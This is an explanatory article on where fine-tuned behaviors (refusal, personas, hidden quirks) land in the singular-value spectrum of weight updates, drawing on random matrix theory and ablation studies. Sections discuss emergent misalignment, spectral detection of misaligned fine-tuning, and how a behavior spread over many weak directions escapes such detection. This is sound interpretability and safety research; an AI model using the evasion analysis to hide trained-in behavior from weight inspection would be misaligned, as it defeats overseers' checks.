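# Do behavioral edits sit in the spectral outliers or the random bulk of weight matrices?

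## Weight updates, singular values and three versions of the question

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Most of its parameters are in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer represents the text so far as long lists of numbers and multiplies those lists by several of these matrices. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets the values in the matrices. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on much less data, which shifts those values and turns a predictor of web text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

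Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives the weight update, written ΔW:

ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

A weight update has the same shape as the matrix it changes. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with around eight billion parameters, the update contains 16.8 million numbers, most of them tiny. Part of the update reflects the content of the training data, and part presumably reflects accidents, such as the order of the examples. Random matrix theory, a branch of probability, describes what a large matrix looks like when its entries are random. Researchers can use it to separate the few directions of an update that stand out (the outliers) from the mass that looks like noise (the bulk), and ask which of the two holds a trained-in behavior. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to find a hidden behavior by inspecting weights, or who worries that later training or compression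 will erase a wanted one.

### How fine-tuning produces an update

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The developer collects example answers, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each of their tokens. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and training widens the gap between their log-probabilities. The DPO objective, given, for example, in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), measures each answer against a frozen reference model, so it depends on how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer, regardless of that answer's initial probability.

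In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program checks them (for example, by comparing the final number in a math problem or running a test suite on code), and training makes the successful ones more likely. GRPO, a common variant, scores each answer relative to the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) restricts the update and can be used with any of these methods. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, whose product BA (times a fixed scale) is the update. With r = 64, a 4096 by 4096 update has about 524,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, but it can act along at most 64 directions.

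### Singular values, energy and stable rank

"Direction" has an exact meaning here, which comes from singular value decomposition. Every matrix, whatever its shape, is a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each v is an input direction and each u is an output direction, both of length one. A v and its u together make a singular direction, and the singular value σ gives its strength. By convention, the singular values are listed from largest to smallest. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

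The matrix with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) maps the input (0.6, 0.8) to (10, 0) and the perpendicular input (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 5). Both inputs have length one and the outputs are also perpendicular, so the singular values are the output lengths, 10 and 5. Any other input is a weighted sum of these two. Truncation keeps some singular directions and deletes the rest. Deleting the weaker direction here leaves a matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0).

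The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, here 100 + 25 = 125. It also equals the sum of the squared entries, 36 + 64 + 16 + 9, which makes it a natural measure of the total size of a change. The stronger direction accounts for 80% of the energy.

Researchers often want one number for how concentrated an update is. The ordinary rank, which counts the nonzero singular values, is no use for this because full fine-tuning leaves hardly any singular value at exactly zero. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) also points out that a tiny perturbation can change the rank. Stable rank is a less sensitive alternative, defined as the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction. For the example it is 125/100 = 1.25. It lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and equals the rank when all the nonzero singular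 values are equal. Ipsen and Saibaba also give a case where the two measures are far apart. If each singular value is half the one before, an n by n matrix has rank n, but its stable rank never exceeds 4/3, however large n is. Several other measures of concentration are in use, and they can give very different results for the same update.

### What chance alone produces

Suppose fine-tuning had added nothing to an m by n matrix except independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The Marchenko-Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967, gives the distribution of the singular values as the matrix grows. They fill the range

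from τ|√m − √n| to τ(√m + √n)

and almost none fall outside it. The upper end is the Marchenko-Pastur edge. The law does not require bell-shaped noise. Rudelson and Vershynin (2010), in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, compare it to the central limit theorem: the same range appears for any distribution of entries with the same mean and variance. There is one condition on the very largest singular value, which stays at the edge only if extreme entries are rare enough (technically, if the fourth moment is finite). A handful of huge individual weights can thus push a singular value past the edge without any broad pattern behind it.

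For a 4096 by 4096 matrix with τ = 0.0001, the range runs from 0 to 0.0001 × 2 × √4096 = 0.0128. That value of τ is realistic. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) lists the total size of each update from fine-tuning Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Spread over the weights in question, those totals come to a typical change of about 0.00055 per weight for SFT and 0.00007 for DPO.

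The edge is also sharp at this size, although the law describes the limit of infinitely large matrices. For Gaussian noise, Rudelson and Vershynin bound the probability that the largest singular value exceeds a given threshold. In this example, the probability of exceeding 0.0133 is below one in 100,000. A singular value of 0.015 would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, provided the noise is independent from entry to entry.

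The noise matrix has a total energy of 0.168. Its strongest direction holds about a tenth of one percent of that, and its stable rank is 1,024, a quarter of the maximum. Adding a single direction of strength 0.05, spread evenly over all the entries, changes each weight by about 0.000012. That is an eighth of the noise, too small to notice by checking entries one by one. But the new direction stands out clearly among the singular values, at roughly four times the edge of the bulk. It holds only 1.5% of the energy but lowers the stable rank from 1,024 to about 66. The spectrum is therefore useful for detecting a weak change that many weights share, though a direction below a certain strength never leaves the bulk. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes this threshold, known as the BBP transition.

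The bulk is the set of singular values within the range expected for a random matrix of the same shape and entry variance, here 0 to 0.0128. An outlier is a singular value outside that range. Outliers usually lie above the range, but in matrices that are not square they can also lie below it. For example, a 4864 by 896 matrix, a shape found in Qwen2.5-0.5B, has a range of about 0.0040 to 0.0100 at the same τ, so a singular value of 0.001 would be an outlier. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) found such small outliers in the weights of pretrained models. Unless otherwise noted, "outlier" here means a singular value above the range.

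Researchers have to estimate τ for a real update, and they do it in different ways. Staats and colleagues take the variance of all the entries. Altaf compares an update with a random matrix of the same shape and total size, which is equivalent. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) uses the median squared singular value, which a few strong directions barely affect. The choice makes little difference when the outliers hold 1.5% of the energy. If they hold 40%, an edge computed from all the entries is 29% too high for the remaining noise, so some real outliers count as bulk. Two papers can therefore report different numbers of outliers for similar updates even if neither made a mistake.

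Falling inside the noise range does not prove that a direction is noise, because real updates are sums of gradient steps, whose entries are not independent. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026), which studies optimizer steps during training, treats the edge as a reference scale and explicitly not as a reason to discard what lies below it. The same caution seems right for finished updates.

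### Three questions in one

People who ask whether a behavior sits in the outliers or the bulk may have any of three things in mind:

- (a) Does the update's own spectrum have outliers?
- (b) Does the update fall along the principal directions of the pretrained weights, meaning the strongest singular directions of W?
- (c) Which part of the update carries the behavior?

Answering (a) requires decomposing ΔW and comparing the result with noise, without running the model. Question (b) also involves W. One way to measure this is to take the strongest k input and output directions of W and compute the share of the update's energy that lies between them. For a random update, that share would average k²/(mn), or 0.06% for the top 100 directions of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so a share well above or below that is informative. Answering (c) requires deleting part of the update and running the model to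 see which behavior remains.

Mixing up (a), (b) and (c) makes compatible findings look contradictory. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concluded that RLVR "learns off the principals", meaning the main directions of W. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that the first singular direction of an RLVR update, ΔW, accounts for most of the gain in reasoning. Both can be right, because the main direction of ΔW need not be one of the main directions of W.

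Staats and colleagues deleted groups of singular values from BERT, an older and smaller language model. Removing the smallest ones before fine-tuning did little harm to the final accuracy, while removing them afterward did a lot, and they warn that pruning an aligned model could erase its alignment. They decomposed the fine-tuned matrix rather than the update, so their result doesn't show that the new behavior sits in the update's random bulk. A strong, outlying piece of ΔW can lie along a direction where W itself is weak, and deleting that direction from the fine-tuned matrix would then remove the strong piece too.

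A toy model shows how independent the answers are. Let W be a diagonal matrix with entries 10, 3 and 1, so that the first coordinate is its principal direction. Fine-tuning adds a diagonal update with entries 0, 0.8 and 0.1. Suppose noise alone could account for singular values up to 0.2. Suppose also that the second output sets the style of the reply, and that the model refuses whenever the third output exceeds 1.05.

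A harmful prompt is represented as the list (1, 1, 1). Before fine-tuning, the outputs are 10, 3 and 1, and the model complies. Afterward they are 10, 3.8 and 1.1, and it refuses. The update has an outlier, the 0.8 added to the second output, but the update does not fall along the principal direction of W, because the first output is unchanged. The refusal comes from the 0.1 added to the third output, which lies under the noise edge and holds 1.5% of the update's energy. Removing the outlier returns the model to its old style but it still refuses, while removing only the weak direction makes it comply in the new style.

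Each answer can change while the others stay the same. If the 0.8 moves from the second place on the diagonal to the first, the update falls mainly along the principal direction, but its singular values are unchanged. If we keep the original update but make refusal depend on the second output exceeding 3.5, the outlier now carries the behavior, even though no weight has changed.

The toy example uses a contrived threshold, but the reason for its result is general. For an input x, the update adds the sum of the terms σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ to the output, so a direction's effect depends on both its singular value and the input's component along it. If harmful prompts have a component of 20 along a direction with singular value 0.1, that direction adds 2 to the output. If they have a component of 0.5 along a direction with singular value 0.8, it adds only 0.4. Later layers then determine which of the two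 differences affects the text. The spectrum of ΔW contains no information about the inputs, so an answer to (a) can suggest an answer to (c) but cannot establish it.

Ye and colleagues delete all but the first direction of an update, then enlarge that direction until it is as big as the whole update was. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same procedure. If the direction holds 4% of the update's energy, this multiplies it by five. Ye and colleagues say that without the scaling it would be too small to take effect. The test therefore establishes that the direction points the right way, but not that it produced the update's effect at the strength training gave it.

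### A tail is not a bulk

Much of the confusion comes from the word "tail". The tail of a matrix is everything past a cutoff the researcher picked, such as the first or the sixteenth singular direction. The bulk is the part that noise could have produced, and it need not match the tail.

Altaf counted how many singular values in thirteen publicly released updates exceed the largest one that a random matrix of the same size would have. The average per matrix ranges from 22 in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B to 243 in Qwen3-8B. If a researcher keeps only the first direction of such an update and calls the rest the tail, that tail contains between 21 and 242 outliers on average. If the behavior then weakens, the cause may be the loss of those outliers and not of the bulk. In the RLVR updates that Ye and colleagues studied, the first singular value is conspicuously large, but the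 later ones hold nearly all the energy. These later values fall off in a regular pattern across layers and models, which Ye and colleagues attribute to training rather than noise.

The difference between "tail" and "bulk" is even greater for LoRA updates. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA updates with at most 64 nonzero singular values, mostly by DPO, and split them into a "head" (the first 16 directions) and a "tail" (directions 17 to 64). As a full-size matrix, such an update has no Marchenko-Pastur bulk, because every singular value past the 64th is exactly zero. Comparing it with full-size noise is close to meaningless. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, 64 equally strong directions with the same total energy as the noise would each have a singular value four times the noise edge, even if their orientations were random. LoRA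 updates need their own noise reference, such as the product of two thin random matrices. The head and tail findings are good evidence on (c), but they concern strong and weak learned directions and provide little evidence about outliers and noise.

### What counts as a behavioral edit

A behavioral edit here means a weight update meant to change how a model behaves. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for weapons, giving it a persona or a set of values, and training in a hidden quirk, which is a habit the model shows only in certain situations or denies when asked. Safety training, the post-training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave acceptably, is the kind with the most at stake.

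Few spectral studies measure this kind of update in isolation. Altaf's own SFT runs use Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and the DPO runs use UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The released models that Altaf measured had broad post-training in which refusal was at most one part, and some specialize in code or mathematics. Zhu and colleagues looked mainly at models trained on math and code, along with a few agents and preference-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues came somewhat closer by training two versions of one model to solve problems differently, one quickly and directly and the other step by step, which is at least a difference in manner.

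The gap could affect where an edit ends up. Instruction tuning changes nearly every reply, so nearly every training example pushes the weights in some of the same directions. A quirk that appears on one prompt in a thousand doesn't get this consistent push. Zhang and colleagues suggest that directions shared across prompts accumulate in the head of an update while conditional behavior stays scattered through the tail, but they call this a plausible explanation, not a demonstrated mechanism. If it is correct, judging narrow edits by the spectra of general instruction tuning would make them seem more concentrated and easier to find than they are.

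## What theory predicts about a learned behavior's place in the spectrum

### What examples share adds up fastest

A layer takes an input vector x and computes the output h = Wx. For each token of a training example, backpropagation (the standard algorithm for computing gradients) gives an error vector δ, whose entries are the rates at which the loss changes as each entry of h increases. Raising the weight in row i and column j affects only the ith output, in proportion to xⱼ, so it changes the loss in proportion to δᵢxⱼ. The gradient for one token is therefore the outer product δxᵀ, the matrix of these products. With δ = (3, −1) and x = (1, 2), its rows are (3, 6) and (−1, −2). Such a matrix has only one singular direction, with x on the input side and δ on the output side. Ye and colleagues derive the same form for RLVR, where the answer's score multiplies each outer product.

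Plain gradient descent subtracts these matrices from W, scaled by the learning rate, so the final update is a sum of many outer products. Suppose each of N examples contributes the same matrix of strength s, plus a leftover of size 1 that averages to zero and is independent of the other leftovers. Size here is the square root of energy. The shared parts add up to a matrix of strength sN. The leftovers partly cancel, and their sum has energy N on average, so its size is about √N. With 10,000 examples, the shared part grows 10,000-fold and the leftover part about 100-fold.

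The shared part also stands out more easily because it is concentrated in one direction. If the leftovers scatter over an n by n matrix like independent entries, the noise edge of their sum is 2√(N/n), which is about 3.1 for N = 10,000 and n = 4096. Over the same 10,000 examples, a shared part with s = 0.001 adds up to 10, about three times the edge, although it makes up only a millionth of the energy in any one example's gradient.

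This growth levels off once the model reliably produces the shared feature, because the errors that teach the feature shrink toward zero. A second pass over the same data does little to increase the shared part relative to the leftovers, because it repeats the same leftovers and both parts roughly double. N is therefore better thought of as the number of distinct examples than the number of training steps.

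What counts as shared depends on the training method. SFT reinforces everything the example answers have in common, including their format and tone. In DPO, whatever the preferred and rejected answers have in common largely cancels. GRPO has a similar effect within each group of answers because the relative scores sum to zero. Shared style should therefore dominate the outliers of an SFT update, while differences between good and bad answers should dominate those of a DPO or GRPO update.

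### When a signal leaves the bulk

How strong must the shared part be to stand out? Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found a sharp threshold for covariance matrices, and the BBP transition bears their initials. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved the version for singular values, which is the one that applies to weight updates. Add a signal θuvᵀ, with strength θ, output direction u and input direction v, to n by n noise whose entries have standard deviation τ. For large n:

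- If θ ≤ τ√n, the strongest singular value stays at the noise edge, 2τ√n, and its direction is unrelated to the signal.
- If θ > τ√n, an outlier appears at θ + τ²n/θ. The squared overlap between its direction and the true one is 1 − τ²n/θ².

The squared overlap is the squared dot product of the observed and true unit vectors, so 1 means they coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. In a square matrix it is the same for inputs and outputs. (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi state their result for rectangular matrices with entries of variance 1/m. Setting the two dimensions equal and multiplying the strengths by τ√n gives the formulas above.)

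In the running example, with n = 4096 and τ = 0.0001, the threshold is 0.0064 and the edge is 0.0128.

| True strength θ | Signal energy relative to noise | Strongest singular value | Squared overlap | Signal lost if the strongest direction goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0050 | 0.015% | 0.0128 | 0 | none |
| 0.0080 | 0.04% | 0.0131 | 0.36 | 59% |
| 0.0128 | 0.1% | 0.0160 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 0.0500 | 1.5% | 0.0508 | 0.98 | over 99.9% |

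A signal of 0.008 can produce an outlier even though noise alone reaches 0.0128, because the outlier combines signal and noise. The strongest singular direction is the pair of input and output directions with the largest response, and that pair can tilt away from the true signal to pick up some noise. At θ = 0.0128, the signal contributes 0.0096 to the outlier and the noise contributes the other 0.0064. The tilt also explains why the outlier's directions overlap only partly with the signal's.

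The last column of the table follows from the same formulas. Deleting the strongest direction removes a fraction 1 − (τ√n/θ)⁴ of the signal, measured along its true directions. This fraction increases quickly as θ rises above τ√n, so deleting the outlier should remove most of a behavior that depends on one direction, even if the outlier is only modestly above the edge.

A signal below the threshold can still work inside the model. If θ = 0.005, an input along v produces 0.005 along u, while the noise typically contributes only 0.0001. A later layer that responds to u receives a signal fifty times the noise. The signal is harder to find in the spectrum without knowing u or v, because noise alone gives a larger response for some other pair of directions. In theory, then, a learned behavior may produce no outlier.

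### Behaviors made of many weak directions

A single direction produces no outlier only if it has less than 1/n of the noise's energy, or 0.024% here. A behavior spread over many perpendicular directions can have much more energy without producing one. In an unrefereed draft, *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, Gupta (2026) expresses this as a critical rank. A signal with fixed energy, divided equally among the directions, produces outliers only when the number of directions is below that rank. For a square matrix, the critical rank is n times the ratio of signal energy to noise energy. A signal with 1% of the noise's energy can therefore be spread over 41 directions without producing outliers, and one with 10% over about 410. The second figure is rough because the theorem treats the number of directions as fixed while n grows.

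That much follows from the standard formulas. Gupta hopes to use it to detect misaligned models, assuming that misaligned fine-tuning concentrates its energy while harmless fine-tuning of the same size spreads it out. Gupta acknowledges in the draft that nobody has tested whether harmless fine-tuning does this, and it looks doubtful given how many outliers Altaf counted in ordinary released models.

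Some behaviors should also be hard to spread across many weak directions, because changes that share an output direction combine into a single stronger one. Suppose a model learns to refuse a hundred kinds of request, each with its own perpendicular input direction and a strength of 0.001, far below the threshold of 0.0064. If all of them push the output the same way, their sum has the form u(v₁ + v₂ + …)ᵀ, a single direction with strength 0.001 × √100 = 0.01, which is enough to produce an outlier. To stay in the bulk, a behavior must vary in both its inputs and its outputs. Refusal seems a good candidate for concentration because it ends in much the same reply whatever the request, unlike a large collection of unrelated facts.

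Ye and colleagues found an asymmetry of this kind in RLVR. They trained a rank-1 LoRA update and compared its direction with the first direction of a full update. The two were closer on the output side than on the input side. The result concerns mathematical reasoning and doesn't show that refusal works the same way.

### When the top directions recover a persona

The argument so far assumes one signal in noise. Real fine-tuning teaches several things at once, and the strongest direction may belong to any of them. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) considers data that teach both a task and a persona that all the examples share. Its motivating example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misaligned on unrelated questions. The paper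 proves that, under stated conditions, the top k singular directions of the update recover the persona.

The theorem splits each example's gradient into a persona part and a task part, and makes three assumptions:

- **Coherence.** The persona part uses the same k directions, in the same proportions, in every example. Only its overall size varies.
- **Task complexity.** The average task gradient has size M, spread about evenly over r directions. Individual examples deviate from it independently, by a typical size of at most d.
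- **Surprise.** The weakest persona direction has an average strength a per example that is much greater than both M/√r and d/√N.

Define

ε = M/(a√r) + C·d/(a√N)

where C is a constant. If ε is below 1, the largest angle between the space spanned by the update's top k directions and the persona's true space has a sine of at most ε/(1 − ε), for inputs and outputs alike. If ε is below 1/2, there must also be a gap in the spectrum after the kth singular value.

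The proof treats everything except the persona as a disturbance. Over N examples, the persona part builds up k singular values of at least Na. By the definition of ε, the disturbance's largest singular value is at most Naε. Adding a disturbance to a matrix can't move any of the matrix's singular values by more than the disturbance's largest singular value, so the top k values are still at least Na(1 − ε) and the rest are at most Naε.

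Suppose a equals M and N is large enough to make the second term negligible. A task spread over 100 directions gives ε = 0.1, so the angle is at most about 6 degrees. A task spread over four directions gives ε = 0.5, so the bound on the sine is 1, which doesn't restrict the angle.

The first term of ε doesn't depend on N, so more data raises both the persona and the average task above the noise but doesn't help separate them from each other. More data shrinks only the second term, which the theorem bounds conservatively, using the noise's total size (its Frobenius norm) instead of its largest singular value. For noise with independent entries and n = 4096, the largest singular value is 32 times smaller than the total size, so a persona could be recoverable well outside the theorem's conditions.

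Of the assumptions, surprise is the one I would expect narrow behavioral edits to strain most.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that a persona produces large gradients because the pretrained model assigns a low probability to it accompanying the task. When the model already gives the association a moderate probability, as with insecure code presented for teaching purposes, the gradients are small and the theorem gives no guarantee. The same could be true of safety training on a model that already refuses most harmful requests. It could also be true of a quirk that appears in one example in a thousand, since that rarity divides a by a thousand and leaves M unchanged.

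The task may also have a strong common direction of its own, such as a fixed answer format, which violates the assumption of an even spread. The top direction would then encode the format. A persona is mathematically no different from any other strong shared pattern, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the top directions to judge what they represent.

The theorem also does not fully cover LoRA, which the experiments use. It applies to a sum of gradients, but LoRA trains the thin matrices B and A. By default B starts at zero and A starts random, so the early update can respond only to the r random input directions in A. The theorem does not cover how A later aligns with the persona's inputs.

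Their measurements fit the single-direction case (k = 1) fairly well. The first singular value averages 2.3 times the second after training on bad medical advice, and 2.8 times after training on politically slanted financial advice. In the insecure-code experiment, they retrained the model while blocking the gradient along each matrix's top direction. Misaligned answers, not counting incoherent ones, fell from 4.0% to 0.0%, while the rate of insecure code on the training task only fell from 93.9% to 92.3%. This is good evidence that the top direction mattered for the persona and was not essential to the task. But they chose datasets for which the assumptions plausibly hold, so the results are weak evidence about how often those assumptions hold elsewhere.

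### Noise with a structure of its own

Some of a layer's input directions are much stronger than others, so independent noise describes its inputs poorly. Suppose one direction holds 10% of the inputs' energy, about 410 times the average share in 4096 dimensions. Even if the errors are purely random, the update will be about √410 ≈ 20 times stronger along that direction than along a typical one. In the running example this produces a singular value of about 0.13, ten times the Marchenko-Pastur edge, so an outlier does not prove that the layer learned anything. This outlier's input direction reflects what the layer usually receives, but its output direction is random, so a rerun on fresh examples would reproduce only the input direction.

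The BBP transition itself also occurs with many kinds of structured noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove it for any noise whose singular values settle into a fixed distribution with a definite upper end as the matrix grows. The threshold depends on that distribution. If the density falls to zero at the upper end, as it does in the Marchenko-Pastur distribution, weak signals produce no outliers. If all the noise singular values are equal, there is no threshold. For example, when they all equal 1, a signal of strength 0.1 produces outliers at about 1.05 and 0.95.

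Their result requires the signal's orientation to be random relative to the noise. Learned signals probably violate this, since the input directions that many examples share are also those where the noise is strongest. Outliers are also hard to define in a heavy-tailed spectrum, which Ye and colleagues report for RLVR updates, because the values trail off gradually with no clear edge. A series of learned directions of steadily decreasing strength would produce a similar spectrum.

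### How the optimizer reshapes the spectrum

Few developers use plain gradient descent. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running measure of that weight's recent gradient size. Theorists often approximate it by sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) solves the case of a single training example with input x. Sign descent produces an update with one singular direction, as plain gradient descent would, but its input side is the pattern of signs in x instead of x. If the entries of x follow a bell curve, the squared overlap between x and its sign pattern is about 0.64.

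When a gradient has more than one direction, taking the sign of each entry also creates new directions. For a gradient made of two equally strong random directions, a sign step leaves about 81% of the energy in two directions and spreads the other 19% over others. Some of the weak directions in an AdamW update may therefore be by-products of the optimizer rather than random noise or separate patterns learned from the data.

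Signals buried in noise survive entrywise transformations reasonably well. *Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices* (2023) shows that applying a function to every entry of a signal-plus-noise matrix generally preserves the transition but rescales the signal, though some functions erase it. When the function keeps only each entry's sign and the noise is bell-shaped, the signal keeps about 80% of its strength relative to the noise, which raises the threshold by a quarter. That result covers one transformation of one matrix, whereas AdamW rescales thousands of times and carries averages from step to step. In a partial check by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, blocking the top direction in the raw gradient reduced that direction's average share of the update's size under AdamW from 0.718 to 0.015, so the optimizer did not rebuild it.

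Muon, a newer optimizer, changes the spectrum much more drastically. It makes all the singular values of each step roughly equal, so within a step, a direction that every example shares gets no more weight than one that a few examples produced by chance. Outliers can still build up over many steps. After 1,000 steps of equal size, a direction present in every step has grown to 1,000 times the size of one step, while independent random steps produce a bulk whose edge is at about 2√1000 ≈ 63 times that size. The shared direction still grows as N and the bulk as √N, but N now counts steps instead of examples. Muon also averages gradients over successive steps, which makes neighboring steps more alike and narrows the gap between the shared direction and the bulk.

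Experiments mostly confirm the flattening. Qu and colleagues trained LoRA updates with r = 8 on Llama 2-7B and found a stable rank of about 6 to 7 in the thin matrices under Muon, compared with 3 to 5 under Adam, a close relative of AdamW. But flattening A and B separately does not fully flatten their product. *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) derives a version of Muon that acts on the product and reports a more uniform spectrum. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) found more regular singular values under Muon than under AdamW in the attention matrices of a half-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The spectrum also depends on the data. In the small models of *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), AdamW collapsed the stable rank on language but not on images.

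It is less clear whether the weak directions that Muon amplifies are useful. *Spectrally Targeted Muon* (2026) tested partial versions of the optimizer. Equalizing all but the few largest singular values nearly matched full Muon, while equalizing only the largest gave an early lead that soon vanished. This suggests that the weaker directions of each step contribute a lot to learning. *From SGD to Muon* (2026) suggests the opposite for low-rank fine-tuning. It tested an optimizer with an adjustable degree of flattening on a small Qwen model learning grade-school math with LoRA. The automatic setting stayed near 3 on a scale where 2 is plain gradient descent and the maximum was 50, and ordinary AdamW did best. The paper's explanation is that, with only 32 directions available, equalizing them mainly amplifies noise.

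The choice of optimizer can therefore move an edit within the spectrum without changing much about what the model learns. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B on four commercial tasks with each optimizer. The resulting models performed about equally well on the tasks, although the Muon versions retained more of their general ability to follow instructions. O'Neill and colleagues did not compare the spectra of the updates. That comparison would show directly how much a learned skill's location in the spectrum depends on the skill and how much on the optimizer.

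## What the outliers and the bulk do in pretrained weights

Researchers applied random matrix theory to whole weight matrices years before they applied it to updates, and several deleted parts of a matrix to see what stopped working. Their results don't carry over directly to updates, because a pretrained matrix W is the sum of a random starting matrix and everything the model has learned since. Part of W's bulk may be starting values that training never overwrote. Subtracting W(before) from W(after) cancels those values, so any bulk in ΔW must come from fine-tuning.

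### Heavy tails or a random bulk

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, examined the squared singular values of weight matrices in image classifiers. Small or old networks such as LeNet5 had a Marchenko-Pastur bulk and a few outliers, with a clear scale separating the two. In larger networks, such as AlexNet and Inception, the spectrum trailed off gradually, with no such scale. Martin and Mahoney call these spectra heavy-tailed and attribute them to correlations that training builds up at every scale. They also produced the whole range of spectra in one small network by changing the batch size, the number of examples averaged in each training step. As they reduced it from 500 to 2, the spectra of the fully connected layers changed from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and accuracy on new images rose.

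Asking whether something sits in a trained matrix's outliers or its bulk makes little sense if the matrix has no boundary between signal and noise. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) disputes part of this view. They tested eight spectra for a power law, the usual form of a heavy tail, and could reject it in six, including one from AlexNet. They also measured the gaps between neighboring singular values, rescaled so that the average gap is the same everywhere. In a random matrix, very small gaps are rare, and the gaps follow the same curve for many different distributions of entries. The gaps in the trained networks matched that curve in every layer tested. Most singular vectors also looked like Gaussian noise, and in the larger networks only those with the largest singular values clearly did not.

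The two accounts can be partly reconciled, because the density of a spectrum can have an unusual shape while its gaps still look random. For the same reason, passing the gap test is weak evidence that a direction contains nothing learned. In a thought experiment by Thamm and colleagues, a network with random weights labels some data, and a second network of the same design is trained until it copies the first perfectly. The second network's weights then contain everything there was to learn but still pass every test of randomness.

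They also trained a small image classifier while keeping its weights close to their starting values. The spectrum of the layer they examined stayed close to the Marchenko-Pastur shape, yet the network classified 50.4% of new images correctly, against 55.2% for a normally trained one and 10% for guessing. The learned change was too small to show against the starting matrix. They therefore recommend decomposing the change instead of W. In their own decomposition, the change consisted of a random bulk plus a low-rank part that encoded relevant information.

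Fine-tuning makes the size problem much worse. Suppose W is 4096 by 4096 and the random part of its entries has a standard deviation of 0.02, a common starting value. By the threshold formula, a signal needs a strength above 0.02 × √4096 = 1.28 to leave W's bulk. The learned direction in the running example has a strength of 0.05. That is four times the edge of the update's own bulk, so the direction is obvious in ΔW, but it would have to be about 26 times stronger to produce an outlier in the spectrum of the finished model.

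### Deleting parts of the attention matrices

*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, by Kasun Dewage and colleagues, reports the most direct test on language models. They decomposed the attention matrices of 11 pretrained models, from BERT to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The attention part of each layer moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices determine which tokens to draw on, the value matrix determines what to take from them, and the output matrix writes the result back.

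Dewage and colleagues estimated a noise edge for each matrix and called every singular value above it an outlier. In four of the models they then set some of the weights or singular values to zero and ran three multiple-choice benchmarks: HellaSwag (picking the plausible continuation of a text), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). Guessing scores about 25%, 25% and 50%. These are the scores before and after deleting singular values:

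| Model | Singular values deleted | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | all 112,458 outliers | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| Llama 2-7B | 186,273 from the bulk, as many as there are outliers | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| Llama 1-7B | 139,423 from the bulk, three quarters as many | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| Llama 3-8B, output matrices only | 47,676 from the bulk, as many as there are outliers | 82.1 → 78.9 | 66.0 → 60.6 | 81.2 → 79.7 |
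| Llama 3-8B, value matrices only | 7,013 from the bulk, as many as there are outliers | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

Mistral scores little better than chance when its outliers are removed. The Llama models mostly keep their performance when a similar share of bulk values is removed, though their MMLU scores drop noticeably. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the outliers encode the dominant part of what the model learned and that the bulk is not pure noise.

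The comparison is loose because no model went through both tests. They deleted outliers only in Mistral and bulk values only in the Llama models. The deletions also match in number but not in energy. In Mistral, the outliers hold between 75% and 88% of the energy in the query, key and output matrices, and 44% in the value matrices. Deleting a random half or so of the bulk in Llama 2 removed only about 9% of the energy in its attention matrices. A model that loses most of the energy in its attention weights is unlikely to work, wherever the noise edge lies.

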